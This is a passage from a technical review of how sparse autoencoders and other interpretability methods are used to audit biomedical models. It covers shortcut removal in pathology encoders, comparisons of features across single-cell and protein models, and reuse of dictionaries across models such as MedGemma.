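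An earlier measure, the Robustness Index, counts neighbouring tiles instead of measuring distances. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen introduced it in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025). Virchow2 was the only encoder they tested in which cancer type outweighed the hospital. According to the summary of their results in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), classification errors came from confusion with other tissue from the same hospital.

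Laboratories already have ways to reduce these differences. Stain normalisation recolours the images to a common standard, and batch correction adjusts the embeddings so that groups of slides match. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that Kömen and colleagues tried both together and still found drops in performance between hospitals. Sparse autoencoders might isolate the unwanted information more precisely, which is one reason to try them.

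### PICASSO: naming what a classifier uses

In a June 2026 preprint, Kim and colleagues describe PICASSO, a framework of two networks built around frozen Virchow2 embeddings. The first is a TopK sparse autoencoder, trained on over 120 million tissue patches from 32 cancer types. It turns each embedding of 1,280 numbers into 40,960 features, which they call concepts, and keeps the 30 strongest. About 10,000 of the concepts are active on more than 0.1% of patches.

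Thirty concepts explain over 80% of the variance in the embeddings. The remaining variance could still contain information that a diagnostic tool uses, so Kim and colleagues gave several classifiers the reconstructed embeddings instead of the originals. The predictions barely changed, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ) below 0.01.

The second network, Emb2Img, is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and gradually turns it into an image. Kim and colleagues trained it to generate the tissue image that matches a given embedding. They can then strengthen one concept, generate the patch again and show a pathologist what changed. When they strengthened a "lymphocyte" concept, more lymphocytes appeared. Subtle concepts are easier to name from these changes than from a set of example patches. Emb2Img took about 570 GPU-hours, compared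 with 14 for the autoencoder.

The drawings call for some caution because Emb2Img was trained on the embeddings of real patches, and an edited embedding may be unlike any of them. Since the network has learned to draw realistic tissue, it could produce a convincing picture even from such an embedding.

To audit a classifier, Kim and colleagues used integrated gradients, a method that divides the classifier's output among the concepts. All the concepts start at zero and rise together to their actual strengths. Each concept's share is

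share of concept j = strength of j × average slope of the output with respect to j along the way

The shares add up to the total change in output. In the toy classifier from earlier, nuclei contributed 0.6 and glands 1.0 to a score of 1.6. The probability rises by about 0.33, from σ(0) = 0.50 to σ(1.6) ≈ 0.83, and the method attributes about 0.12 of the 0.33 to nuclei and 0.21 to glands.

They applied this to a model that detects breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes, trained on part of a collection of 400 slides from two Dutch hospitals. Removing the five most influential concepts changed the model's answer to "normal" in over 80% of 1,000 sampled images it had classified as tumour. The top concept showed large tumour cells with enlarged nuclei and the second showed a mixture of lymphocytes and tumour cells, both of which a pathologist would look for.

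This is good evidence that the detector uses real signs of cancer, but it doesn't rule out that it also uses a shortcut. Kim and colleagues describe only the top two concepts. They ranked concepts by average influence, so a cue that matters on only a few slides would rank low. A more direct test would check whether any influential concept differs between the two hospitals on the same kind of tissue.

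A second audit examined a classifier that predicts from lung cancer slides whether a tumour has a mutation in the gene EGFR. Doctors use mutation status to help choose a treatment. The two most influential concepts showed "hobnailing", where tumour cells bulge into the space inside a gland, which Kim and colleagues propose as a new sign of the mutation. However, across 530 patients the concepts correlated with mutation status at only 0.19 and 0.33, so even the stronger one accounts for about 11% of the variation. The patients also came from the same public collection used to train both the classifier and the autoencoder. Kim and colleagues say the finding needs validation in independent patients.

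Kim and colleagues also computed embeddings with UNI2 and GigaPath, but they used these to compare classifiers and did not build dictionaries from them. Their claim that PICASSO works across pathology encoders therefore remains untested.

### Removing tissue folds

Tissue sometimes folds over when a technician places it on the slide. To find the concepts for folds, Kim and colleagues labelled 1,000 patches with folds and 1,000 without, then trained a sparse linear classifier that used their concepts to distinguish the two groups. They used Emb2Img to check the concepts the classifier relied on and kept five.

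Next, they deliberately created a shortcut by training a tumour classifier on data in which folds occurred with normal tissue. They then tested it on data in which folds occurred with tumours. Sensitivity, the share of tumour samples the classifier correctly identifies, fell from 0.990 on data with the original bias to 0.612 on the reversed data. Setting the fold concepts to zero raised sensitivity on the reversed data to 0.950, without retraining either Virchow2 or the classifier.

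This is the clearest evidence so far that an auditor can correct a shortcut in a frozen pathology model. But sensitivity covers only the tumour samples, and the main text doesn't report how often the corrected classifier mistook normal tissue for tumour. The two can easily trade off. Suppose the classifier's score is

score = t − 0.8f

where t is the evidence for tumour in the tissue and f is the strength of the fold concept. A normal patch with t = 0.2 and f = 1.5 scores −1.0, which gives a tumour probability of σ(−1.0) ≈ 0.27. With the fold removed, the probability becomes σ(0.2) ≈ 0.55, a false alarm. During training, the fold was enough to mark this patch as normal, so the classifier never had to learn to recognise its tissue as normal. Suppression takes away the shortcut but cannot teach the classifier what it failed to learn.

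Folds are also a fairly easy target because a person can see and label them. A hospital's staining affects every part of a slide and probably involves many features.

### Removing scanner differences

In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) tried to remove scanner differences. They used the frozen encoder H0-mini and small prostate cancer samples from one German hospital to predict whether the cancer would return within five years. For 8,141 samples, they had matching images from two scanners, A and B. Both images showed the same tissue, so a classifier trained to tell the scanners apart had to use differences in how the images were made.

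They trained an autoencoder with 3,840 features on H0-mini's embeddings, then trained a linear classifier to recognise the scanner from those features. They set the features that most strongly indicated scanner B to zero and trained a new linear classifier to predict relapse, using only images from scanner A. They kept the encoder unchanged but, unlike Kim and colleagues, replaced the diagnostic classifier.

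They tested the result on both scanners and on four other sets of images that differed in tissue preparation or scanning. The table gives the AUC multiplied by 100, averaged over five training runs.

| Test images | Original embeddings | All features | 256 removed | 3,500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanners A and B | 68.4 | 69.3 | 69.6 | 69.2 |
| Four other sets | 61.4 | 60.9 | 61.0 | 62.2 |
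| Of these, ScanA.thin | 60.5 | 57.8 | 57.8 | 58.6 |

The gains were small. On the two scanners, most of the improvement came from using the autoencoder itself, and removing 256 features added only about 0.25 points. On the other four sets, the best result was 0.75 points above the original embeddings and required removing 91% of the features. On ScanA.thin, every version with the autoencoder did worse than the original embeddings. Features that separate two scanners are apparently poor indicators of some other differences between slides.

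The best number of features to remove also depends on the images. A hospital would need labelled cases from its own scanner to choose between 256 and 3,500, and with those cases it might do better to retrain the classifier. H0-mini was already one of the more robust encoders in Grisi and colleagues' comparison, so a less robust one might gain more.

Witte and colleagues also measured whether each embedding's nearest neighbours tended to share its relapse outcome or its scanner. Removing scanner features consistently shifted the balance towards the outcome, while removing random features changed little until about a thousand were gone. The method therefore finds scanner information. But predictions hardly improved even though the embeddings became clearly more robust by this measure, so an audit should not treat greater robustness as a substitute for better predictions.

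### What suppression can damage

A feature that tracks a shortcut may also carry medical information. Folded tissue looks darker and more crowded, as many tumours do, so a fold feature might also be weakly active on a dense tumour with no fold. If an auditor sets a feature of strength f and direction d to zero, a linear classifier's score changes by

change in score = −f (w · d)

where w is the list of the classifier's weights. The change is large whenever the feature is active and the classifier gives weight to its direction, whatever caused the feature to activate.

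The autoencoder itself can also cause errors, because Kim and colleagues give the classifier the edited reconstruction. The classifier therefore loses any information the 30 concepts fail to capture, even on slides with no folds.

An auditor can measure the damage by comparing results before and after suppression in four groups:

| Test patches | What worse results after suppression would suggest |
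|---|---|
| Tumour, no fold | The edit removed evidence of cancer |
| Normal, no fold | The edit removed evidence that tissue is normal |
| Tumour, fold | The edit failed to correct the shortcut, or made it worse |
| Normal, fold | The classifier had relied on the fold to recognise normal tissue |

The auditor should repeat the comparison after removing the same number of randomly chosen features of similar strength. This control would be especially useful for *EXPOSE*, because removing 3,500 features leaves a much simpler classifier, which could generalise better for that reason alone.

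Average results can hide harm to particular patients. Khani and Liang warned in 2020 that removing spurious features can reduce accuracy and affect some groups more than others. A pathology audit should therefore report results separately for rare cancers and for each hospital.

Suppression can also be incomplete, because other features may carry the same information. A new probe trained after the edit would show whether scanner information remains. A laboratory can test the diagnostic tool itself by scanning the same slides on two machines and comparing the predictions. Because the tissue is the same, any consistent difference must come from the scanning.

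### Auditing first and retraining afterwards

Some developers use an audit to decide what to change, then retrain the model. Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) did this in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* with a medical language model that reads clinical notes and predicts whether a patient will go home the day after spine surgery. The notes sometimes contain the answer, in phrases such as "anticipate discharge tomorrow".

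Cho and colleagues fine-tuned BioClinicalBERT, a language model for clinical text, on notes from 1,956 hospital stays. They used SHAP to find the words that contributed most to its predictions. In the training notes, they masked any of these words that were also on a prepared list of discharge-related terms. They then trained the same kind of model again on the masked notes and left the test notes unchanged.

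The new model's AUC was 0.85, down from 0.88. Recall, the share of next-day discharges that the model identified, fell from 0.68 to 0.57, while precision rose from 0.61 to 0.66. The predicted probabilities became more accurate, with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, falling from 0.093 to 0.071.

It is hard to tell how much of this came from removing a shortcut. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try masking random words, which might have had a similar effect. They also note that some discharge language reflects legitimate planning. A surgeon who writes "likely home tomorrow" has judged the patient's condition, and a model without that phrase loses useful information. Whether to remove such language depends on whether the hospital wants a second opinion or a forecast for planning beds.

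Their method for selecting notes may have left another shortcut. For patients who went home the next day, they kept only notes from the day of surgery. For the others, they describe excluding notes from the day before discharge onwards, which would keep notes written after the day of surgery if the stay was long. If the model saw those notes, any mention of a second day in hospital would reveal that the patient stayed longer, and a list of discharge terms would not catch it.

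Developers can also retrain the encoder. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that this raised a later version of the Robustness Index for every encoder tested, by 0.048 to 0.366. The largest gain was for Phikon-v2, which rose from 0.470 to 0.836. On one dataset, a measure of how well neighbouring embeddings share a diagnosis fell somewhat. These gains look larger than those in *EXPOSE*, although the two use different measures. The index also has a weakness, because Grisi and colleagues found that fewer than half of the Camelyon tiles contributed to it for any encoder. After fine-tuning, a hospital would also have to revalidate every tool that uses the encoder.

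### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In all these audits, the researchers knew what they were looking for. Kim and colleagues labelled folds, Witte and colleagues compared two scanners, and Cho and colleagues wrote a list of words. The PICASSO autoencoder learned its fold concepts without labels, but Kim and colleagues needed labels to find them among 40,960 concepts.

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations can reveal a shortcut that the user does not already suspect. They trained image models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to some of the training images, all from one class. To check whether a model had learned the shortcut, they added the cue to images it had assigned to other classes. They counted a model as relying on the cue if more than 85% of these images switched to the class paired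 with the cue in training, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

They then tried three kinds of explanation: heat maps of important pixels, scores for human-defined concepts, and lists of the most influential training images. When the researchers knew about the tag or the stripes, heat maps and concept scores could detect them. The blurred background was much harder to detect, even when they knew about it. Heat maps also highlighted the tag in models that did not depend on it.

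To simulate an unsuspected cue, they examined explanations for images without it. The distribution of concept scores did not differ significantly between models with and without the shortcut. Most of the heat maps did differ. In the tag experiment, their similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four methods, where 1 means identical. But this difference is little help to an auditor, who has no normal model for comparison and could not identify the shortcut from it.

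In one study, 200 participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. For models with a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people somewhat more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. When the researchers warned participants about possible shortcuts, the median fell to 2 for those who saw concept scores and stayed at 3 for those who saw the other two kinds.

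*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It proposes a way to compare different kinds of explanation when the shortcut is unknown, and its subtitle says that some of them "may be effective". Neither paper tests sparse autoencoders, which might do better because they can suggest concepts that nobody has defined. A fair test would be to plant a shortcut in some pathology classifiers but not others, give the autoencoder to auditors who do not know what the shortcut is, and count both how often they find it and how often they report one that isn't there.

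Auditors can detect some unknown shortcuts without explanations by testing the model at hospitals that did not supply its training data. A large drop in accuracy may indicate a shortcut, although a different mix of patients could also cause it. But if the shortcut also works at the new hospital, accuracy may stay high. For example, a classifier that treats a surgeon's ink marks as a sign of cancer could pass this test at every hospital where surgeons mark suspicious tissue.

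## Do different biomedical models contain the same features?

Sparse autoencoders have given useful results on very different biomedical models, but there is much less evidence that they find the same features in each. If the method works on a new model, an auditor can rerun it and expect features worth testing. If those features also match an earlier model's, the auditor can reuse the earlier names and knows which features to test first. Shared features would also help biologists, because a feature that appears in several separately trained models seems more likely to reflect real biology than a quirk of one training run.

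### One method on two image encoders

In *Sparse Autoencoders For Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues trained Matryoshka autoencoders with the BatchTopK rule for two encoders, the biomedical BiomedParse and the general-purpose DINOv3. They used slices from 1,844 CT and MRI scans from ten institutions, and kept the scans from three of those institutions for testing. They tried 32 combinations of dictionary size and number of active features on each encoder, and repeated the analysis on a copy of BiomedParse with random weights.

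| Measure | BiomedParse | DINOv3 | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (R²) | 0.890–0.941 | 0.649–0.841 | 0.587–0.915 |
| AUC on anatomy tasks, original embeddings | 0.907 | 0.912 | Not reported |
| Share of that AUC kept by ten features | 87.8% | 82.4% | Not reported |
| Single-meaning score | 0.036–0.394 | 0.356–0.714 | 0.038–0.202 |
| Features whose description a language model could pick out | 70 of 100 | 83 of 100 | Not tested |

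The autoencoders reconstructed BiomedParse's embeddings better than DINOv3's, but good reconstruction is weak evidence of useful features. The copy with random weights reached an R² of up to 0.915, yet its features scored an AUC of at most 0.651 on the anatomy tasks.

The shares kept by ten features look better than they are, because guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. For BiomedParse, 87.8% of 0.907 is about 0.80. Measured from chance, the ten features kept

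(0.80 − 0.5) / (0.907 − 0.5) ≈ 73%

of the original performance. The same calculation gives about 61% for DINOv3. This is still a lot for ten features out of thousands.

Wesp and colleagues calculated the single-meaning score from the ten images that activate a feature most strongly. For each pair of images, they divided the number of organs visible in both by the number visible in either. If one image shows the liver and spleen and the other shows the liver and a kidney, the overlap is 1/3. They multiplied the average overlap by a second number, which is high when a few organs dominate the ten images. DINOv3's features scored much higher, while BiomedParse's worst settings did no better than random weights. A feature for something other than anatomy, such as a scanner's noise pattern, would score badly even if it had a single clear meaning.

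The last row of the table comes from a test with the medical language model MedGemma. One run of MedGemma described each feature from its images, and another run tried to pick the right description out of five. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The same model wrote and judged the descriptions, so it could score well even if it made the same mistakes in both runs.

The method therefore works on both encoders, although the best settings differed. The best autoencoder for BiomedParse kept about 160 active features per image in its full dictionary, compared with about 40 for DINOv3. An auditor who reuses a method for another model should expect to retune it.

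Wesp and colleagues suggest that a rich representation matters more for interpretability than training on medical images. Their comparison can't establish this because it covers only two encoders, BiomedParse and DINOv3, which also differ in architecture and embedding size. It also can't show which encoder has clearer features for disease, because the scans showed normal anatomy.

They left comparing the two encoders' concepts to future work, but one of their demonstrations hints that the concepts may differ. They asked a language model to choose features matching a request for abdominal CT slices from an elderly patient, then searched for images with those features. DINOv3's dictionary had three features specific to abdominal CT, and its search returned images of the abdomen. BiomedParse's dictionary had none, and its search returned images of the chest. This was a single request, and another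 training run might have found the missing feature.

### Two atlases of single-cell features

*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* applies the same TopK autoencoder design to every layer of Geneformer and scGPT. Each autoencoder has four features per activation dimension and keeps 32 active for each input activation. The resulting feature atlases contain 82,525 active features for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT.

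Autoencoders reconstructed scGPT's activations better than Geneformer's, explaining 90.2% of the variance on average compared with 81.7%. But 31.0% of scGPT's features matched a biological database, compared with 52.4% of Geneformer's. It is hard to say whether the models caused these differences, because Geneformer's autoencoders learned from K562 leukaemia cells, while scGPT's learned from immune, kidney and lung cells in Tabula Sapiens, a public collection.

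Kendiukhov, who built both atlases, also grouped features that tend to be active together. Geneformer had 6 to 12 groups per layer and scGPT had 5 to 7, even though Geneformer's dictionaries were more than twice as large. Kendiukhov takes this to mean that biology determines the number of groups more than the model does. That inference seems weak, because the number also depends on the grouping algorithm's resolution setting. Even if two models had the same number of groups, those groups could have little in common.

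One part of the method gave very different results on the two models. Kendiukhov removed 50 well-labelled features from each and compared the change in output for genes linked to the feature's label with the change for other genes. In Geneformer, the median ratio was 2.36, so the effects were concentrated on the expected genes. In scGPT, it was 0.98, and none of the 50 features reached 2. But the scGPT test set every gene's activity to 1.0 because the original values had not been saved. The test therefore hasn't yet transferred to scGPT, though the failure may be due more to the input than to the model.

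The atlas also overstates one difference between the models. It describes Geneformer as trained to predict the next gene, but Kendiukhov's own later code loads it as a model that, like scGPT, fills in hidden genes.

### Do the features affect each other in the same way?

That later work, Kendiukhov's (2026) *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, compares how features influence each other. Kendiukhov removed one feature at a time and traced its links to features in later layers, much as in the study of Geneformer's layer 5 described earlier. Three setups with Geneformer and one with scGPT, each using 200 cells, gave 96,892 links in total, of which 37,088 joined two features that both had a biological label.

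Kendiukhov then replaced the features with their labels. For example, if removing a "Golgi organisation" feature changed a "protein insertion into membrane" feature, the link became a pair of those two labels. Geneformer had 13,698 distinct pairs and scGPT had 3,511, with 1,142 appearing in both. Randomly shuffling the labels gave an average of 107.3 shared pairs, so the models shared 10.6 times as many pairs as expected by chance.

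scGPT and Geneformer show some real agreement. About a third of scGPT's pairs also occur in Geneformer, where they make up only 8% of pairs. However, a pair counted as shared if it appeared in any of the three Geneformer setups, and random shuffling is an easy baseline to beat.

Each feature's label comes from the twenty genes that activate it most. Two features that respond to the same genes will often get related labels, and removing one will often change the other in any network that passes on information about those genes. For example, one of the strongest shared pairs runs from "cholesterol biosynthesis" to "sterol biosynthesis", which have genes in common because cholesterol is a sterol. Random shuffling breaks up such pairs, which makes the real number look high even if neither model has learned how one process affects another. A stricter test would swap labels only between links whose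 features share similar numbers of genes, and repeat the analysis on models with random weights.

Kendiukhov also started from the features with the most labels, which invites the annotation bias described earlier. The same bias affects the claim that pairs related to disease were 3.59 times as likely as others to appear in both models, because biologists have studied disease processes more closely and databases therefore describe them in more detail. The keywords used to define "disease" also matched 1,073 of the 1,126 labels, so the comparison depends on the remaining 53.

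A second apparent agreement between the models looks like a coincidence. The share of links joining features with at least one label in common was 52.9% in Geneformer and 53.0% in scGPT. Kendiukhov calls this a universal constant that probably reflects how biological knowledge is organised. But the Geneformer figure comes from dictionaries trained only on leukaemia cells. With dictionaries also trained on Tabula Sapiens, as scGPT's were, it rose to 68.5% on the same kind of cells.

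The models also differed in which features had the most links. In Geneformer's main setup, these included features for Golgi organisation and RNA methylation. In scGPT, they were mostly features for mitochondrial energy production and ribosomal RNA processing. Effects were stronger in scGPT, averaging 1.40 standard deviations against 0.72 in Geneformer on the same kind of cells. Geneformer's average also depended on the cells used, rising to 0.98 on leukaemia cells with the same dictionaries. An auditor who compares models on different cells could easily mistake a difference between the cells for one between the models.

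If agreement between models is a sign of real biology, predictions based on shared links should be more accurate than the rest. Kendiukhov checked this against CRISPR experiments on K562 cells. Predictions from all the links got the direction of the change right 56.4% of the time, compared with 57.3% for links found in both models and 50% for guessing. This suggests that a second model does little to confirm findings from the first, at least for the effects of individual genes.

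### Matching features one to one

Shared labels are a loose test of whether two models contain the same feature. Suppose that one feature in Geneformer responds to B cells and one in scGPT responds to T cells, and that a database labels both "lymphocyte activation". On two B cells followed by two T cells, their strengths might be

Geneformer's feature: (4, 4, 0, 0)

scGPT's feature: (0, 0, 4, 4)

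The labels agree perfectly, but the features are never active on the same cell. Comparing labels can also miss a real match. If both models have a feature for a process that no database describes, neither feature gets a label. About 48% of Geneformer's features and 69% of scGPT's have no label.

One-to-one matching avoids labels by running the same inputs through both models. If fₙ is the strength of a feature in model A on input n, and gₙ is the strength of a feature in model B, their correlation is

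r = Σ(fₙ − f̄)(gₙ − ḡ) / √[Σ(fₙ − f̄)² × Σ(gₙ − ḡ)²]

where f̄ and ḡ are the averages. In the example, r is −1. Researchers could call two features a match if each correlates best with the other and r stays high on new inputs. They would have to use the features' strengths instead of their directions, because different models arrange their activations differently.

Comparing features by direction can be misleading even within one model. In Geneformer, only 2–3% of features pointed in a similar direction to any feature in the next layer. But when Kendiukhov compared layers by activity, at least 97% of features strongly tended to be active together with some feature in the other layer.

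The result also needs a ceiling and a floor. As Paulo and Belrose found in a language model, two autoencoders trained on the same activations may share only about 30% of their features. Two different models can hardly be expected to do better. A network with random weights would also produce some matches. A fairer measure is therefore

agreement = (matches between models − matches with a random network) / (matches between two runs on one model − matches with a random network)

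For instance, if 20% of features match between models, 5% match with a random network and 30% match between two runs, the agreement is (20 − 5)/(30 − 5), or 60%. The raw figure of 20% would make the models look much less alike.

Researchers could try this on Geneformer and scGPT now. Kendiukhov trained extra dictionaries for four Geneformer layers on a mixture of leukaemia and Tabula Sapiens cells, so both models have dictionaries suited to the same immune, kidney and lung cells.

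For proteins, *Structure tokens sharpen the feature vocabulary of protein language models* compares features in ESM-2, which reads only amino acid sequences, with features in its successor ESM-3, which can also read a protein's three-dimensional structure. Features that converged between the models identified functional sites with an AUC of 0.925, against 0.661 for features unique to one model. The ESM-3 features that respond most to structural input resembled ESM-2's features more than the other ESM-3 features did (correlations of 0.54 versus 0.45), even though ESM-2 receives no structural input.

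This suggests that the most useful features are also the most widely shared, which would help an auditor. But a correlation of 0.54 means that one feature accounts for only about 29% of the variation in the other. ESM-2 and ESM-3 also come from the same line of research, so they are a fairly easy test of agreement.

### Agreement and disagreement among protein models

Researchers have also compared how well each layer of eight models from two families of protein models, ESM2 and AMPLIFY, captured 22 concepts taken from annotations of human proteins. Basic chemical properties and short sequence motifs were clearest in early layers, secondary structure (such as helices and sheets) in somewhat later layers, and whole functional domains in the middle layers.

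An auditor can use the shared order to decide roughly where to look in a new protein model. The order doesn't show that the models have the same features, because a probe can detect helices from one layer of each model even if one model spreads the information over ten features and the other over a hundred. The information may also have little effect on the output. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) cites findings that the later layers of text-generating language models contribute little to their final predictions, and examines whether the same is true of protein models.

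In the eight-model comparison, training data and compute affected how readily the concepts emerged more than the number of weights did. This is a reason to expect models trained on similar data to agree, even if they differ in size. However, differences between the families are hard to trace to one cause. *recAMPLIFY* (2026), which presents a variant of AMPLIFY, points out that ESM-2 was trained on an earlier release of the protein database UniRef, grouped differently. ESM-2's developers also haven't released their training code or exact data split.

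ESM-2 predicts a hidden amino acid using the sequence on both sides of it, while RITA, a causal model, predicts each amino acid only from those before it. *Structural Locality Differentiates Residue-Tokenised Bidirectional and Causal Protein Language Model Families* trained TopK autoencoders on both models at nine matching depths. It measured structural locality, which is roughly how close together the amino acids linked to a feature lie in the folded protein.

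ESM-2's features were more local in this sense at every depth. The result held for other settings of the measure, for new proteins and for autoencoders trained from different starting points. A plausible reason is that RITA processes amino acids in order. Amino acids 10 and 80 may touch in the folded protein, but RITA has no access to number 80 when it processes number 10. ESM-2 has access to both, so it can more easily represent them as parts of one site.

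ESM-2 and RITA differ in more than reading direction, so comparing them isn't enough to identify the cause. The same work also examined ProtT5, whose encoder sees the whole sequence and whose decoder generates a sequence step by step. Although both parts belong to one model, their locality changed differently with depth, and the curves crossed about 42% of the way through. This makes differences in training data a less likely explanation.

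The comparison also produced a false difference. ProtGPT2 treats short runs of amino acids as single tokens. When the researchers assigned a token's activation to every amino acid in it, ProtGPT2's features seemed very local along the sequence. The effect reversed once they controlled for this, and they left ProtGPT2 out of the main comparison. Models that divide their inputs differently can therefore appear to have different features because of how activations are measured.

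The protein results suggest that concepts can emerge in the same order in different models even when the models' individual features differ. An auditor moving from ESM-2 will probably find more agreement with AMPLIFY, which also learns by filling in hidden amino acids, than with RITA.

### Shared biology or shared data?

Two models may contain the same feature because both learned something true, or because both learned the same errors from shared training data. Every dividing cell has to copy its DNA, for example, so any model that predicts gene activity well should learn which genes are involved. But if a common laboratory method damages certain cells, models trained on data from that method could all develop a feature for the damage.

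Biomedical models often share training data. *Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models* (2026) lists UniRef50 among the training data for both ESM-2 and ProtGPT2, even though the two models have different training objectives. Researchers also tend to take feature labels from the same few databases.

Pathology models share some information that has no medical value. All 20 encoders that Grisi and colleagues tested carried enough information to identify the hospital that supplied a tile. An auditor who assumed that whatever the encoders shared was medically relevant would have wrongly included this shortcut.

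The Platonic representation hypothesis holds that as models become larger and more capable, they represent inputs more similarly, even if one learns from images and another from text, because the same world produced all their data. The idea is attractive for biology, where every model ultimately describes the same cells and molecules.

Critics object that large models also share much of their training data and many design choices, which could make them similar for less interesting reasons. They also argue that some of the measured similarity comes from the measures themselves. If researchers compare two models on 100 images and each embedding has 1,000 numbers, a linear map can generally turn one model's embeddings into the other's exactly, even if both sets are random. Only a test on new images would show that the map is useless. Critics also object that two models may place the same inputs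 close together but differ in their wider arrangement of inputs.

Even if the hypothesis is true, separate audits need not find the same features, since two autoencoders can disagree even about a single model.

Researchers would have to vary the data and the architecture independently to tell whether models agree because of shared biology or shared data. They could train two models with the same architecture on data from different laboratories, with no samples in common. Most matching features should remain if the agreement comes from biology, but many should disappear if it comes from shared data. Training different architectures on identical data would show how much agreement the data can produce when the designs differ. In both experiments, researchers should match features one to one so that shared labels can't create the agreement.

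They could also plant a false pattern, for example by making two unrelated genes rise and fall together in one of the datasets. A feature for the pair should then appear only in models trained on that dataset. A comparison that missed this feature would probably miss real errors in the data too.

Protein models suitable for parts of this experiment already exist. *IsoPLM* trains protein models of three sizes on the same data with the same training recipe, changing only their architecture. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (2025) provides versions of AMPLIFY for each year from 2011 to 2024. Researchers could train autoencoders on both sets of models and count the matching features.

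The yearly versions only partly substitute for models trained on separate data, because a protein database mostly grows from year to year and the 2024 version was probably trained on most of the 2011 version's data. A stricter split would assign each family of related proteins to only one model. Dividing proteins at random would put close relatives in both training sets, so the two models would learn from nearly the same sequences.

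## Can an interpretability tool built for one model be used on another?

How well an auditor can reuse a probe or dictionary built for one model depends on what has changed. If only the data are new, the model still arranges its activations in the same way. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but often only slightly, so much of the arrangement may survive. Two separately trained models arrange their activations differently, so the auditor needs a way to translate between them.

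### The same model on new data

A tool built with one hospital's data will run on another hospital's data if the model is the same, but it may work less well. A dictionary learned from colon tissue, for example, may have no feature for a hair follicle and will represent it with the closest colon features. In *EXPOSE*, features that separated two scanners were little help with slides that differed in other ways.

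Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, tested one feature of the 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma on chest X-rays from two hospitals. They asked the model yes-or-no questions about the X-rays, then reworded the questions and counted a flip if any rewording changed the answer. They found the feature, number 3818, using X-rays from Boston. It is strong for formal questions such as "Is cardiomegaly present?" and weak for casual ones such as "Big heart?". MedGemma tended to answer more cautiously when the feature was strong.

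They then set the feature to zero for every question. On the Boston X-rays, the flip rate fell from 15.6% to 10.8%, and accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points. On X-rays from a hospital in Spain, the flip rate fell from 42.4% to 33.8%, and accuracy fell by 1.5 points. The edit removed 31% of the flips in Boston and 20% in Spain. The Spanish improvement was larger in percentage points, but a larger share of the flips there had other causes.

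This transfer is encouraging but fairly easy. The feature responds to the style of the questions, which changed less than the images did between hospitals because GPT-4 wrote the rewordings for both.

Some of the flips may also have been legitimate, because the test probably included rewordings that deserved a different answer. The Boston test used 4,407 questions, but only 3,266 Boston questions remain in the final benchmark, after another language model removed rewordings that changed the meaning. That model rejected 93.3% of the rewordings based on negation, and the edit helped most with wording close to negation.

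Sadanandan and Behzadan also checked whether MedGemma had become more consistent by ignoring the X-rays. When a blank image replaced the X-ray, 66.4% of its answers stayed the same before the edit and 63.1% after it, so the improvement did not come from ignoring the image. They also tried rewriting every question in one standard form, which needs no access to activations, so a hospital could do it with any model. This lowered the Boston flip rate to 12.4% and reduced accuracy less than the edit did.

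### A base model and its fine-tuned version

Sadanandan and Behzadan took their dictionary from Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma models, rather than training one on MedGemma. They describe both MedGemma and the dictionary as based on Gemma 2, which seems to be a mistake. Google made MedGemma from Gemma 3, and the dictionary they list is for a 4-billion-weight model with 34 layers, whereas the Gemma 2 models have 26, 42 or 46. The "2" in "Gemma Scope 2" most likely refers to the second version of the collection. If so, the dictionary was made for a model closely related to MedGemma, as the experiment requires.

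Whether such a dictionary still fits depends on what fine-tuning changed. Suppose the base model's activation for some input is (3, 2, 0). A dictionary with features along only the first two axes reconstructs it exactly. If medical training strengthens the second feature and produces (3, 4, 0), the dictionary still works. But if training adds a new property along the third axis and produces (3, 2, 1.5), the reconstruction remains (3, 2, 0), and an auditor who looked only at the features would miss the new property.

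A first check is to measure the reconstruction error on the fine-tuned model, using medical inputs. Sadanandan and Behzadan report that the dictionary leaves only 0.54% of the variance unexplained, with about 77 of its 16,384 features active at a time. They do not say whether this figure comes from the activations of MedGemma or the original Gemma model.

Interventions on the fine-tuned model are better evidence. For each of 158 flips, Sadanandan and Behzadan subtracted the change in feature 3818 between the two wordings. On average, this undid 45% of the change in MedGemma's preference for "yes" over "no", and it reversed 23 of the answers. When they instead removed a feature of similar average strength that did not predict flips, the flip rate only fell from 15.6% to 15.4%. Feature 3818 therefore affects MedGemma's answers, whichever model the dictionary came from. This supports reusing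 that one feature, but it does not guarantee that the dictionary contains everything else an auditor would want to find.

Their comparison across layers is less convincing. They report that feature 3818 is strongest at layer 17 and weaker at six other layers. But each dictionary covers a single layer and its numbering is arbitrary, so feature 3818 in layer 10's dictionary is unrelated to feature 3818 in layer 17's. If they instead applied layer 17's dictionary to the other layers, the lower values may partly reflect a poor fit.

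### Fitting a map between unrelated models

An auditor can learn a translation between separately trained models. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* on 11 language models from five families, ranging from 1 to 72 billion weights. They transferred tools from each model to every other, covering 110 ordered pairs.

They start by running both models on the same prompts and saving the activations. If X holds the source model's activations, with one row per prompt, and Y holds the target model's, they look for a table of weights W that turns X into Y. They use ridge regression, which minimises

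‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

after subtracting the average activation from each model. The first term is the translation error. The second penalises large weights, which discourages W from fitting accidents in the data, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

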